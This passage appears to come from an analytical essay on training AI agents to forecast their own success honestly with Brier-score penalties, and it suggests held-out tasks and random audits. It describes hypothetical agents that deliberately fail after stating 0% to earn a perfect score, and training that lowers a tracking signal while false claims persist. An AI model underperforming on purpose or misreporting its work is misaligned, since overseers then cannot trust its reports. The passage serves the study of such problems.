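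A penalty on each report's Brier score avoids the first problem. The expected penalty is then (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when the agent states its true chance, whatever its earlier errors. But an agent that states 0% and deliberately fails gets a perfect score, so training has to reward success as well. For an agent with a 70% chance, honest effort has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the reward for success has to exceed 0.3 to make trying better than failing on purpose. Arghal and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that such scores can fail to produce honest forecasts when the forecaster has a stake in the decision, as an agent does if it earns a fee for every job.

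Any improvement from training may also be narrow. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behavior, the gains in self-prediction did not carry over broadly to other evaluations. So the owner should keep some tasks, graders and random audits out of training. If the tracking signal falls to zero but the audits still find false claims as often as before, training has changed the statistic without making the reports more truthful.
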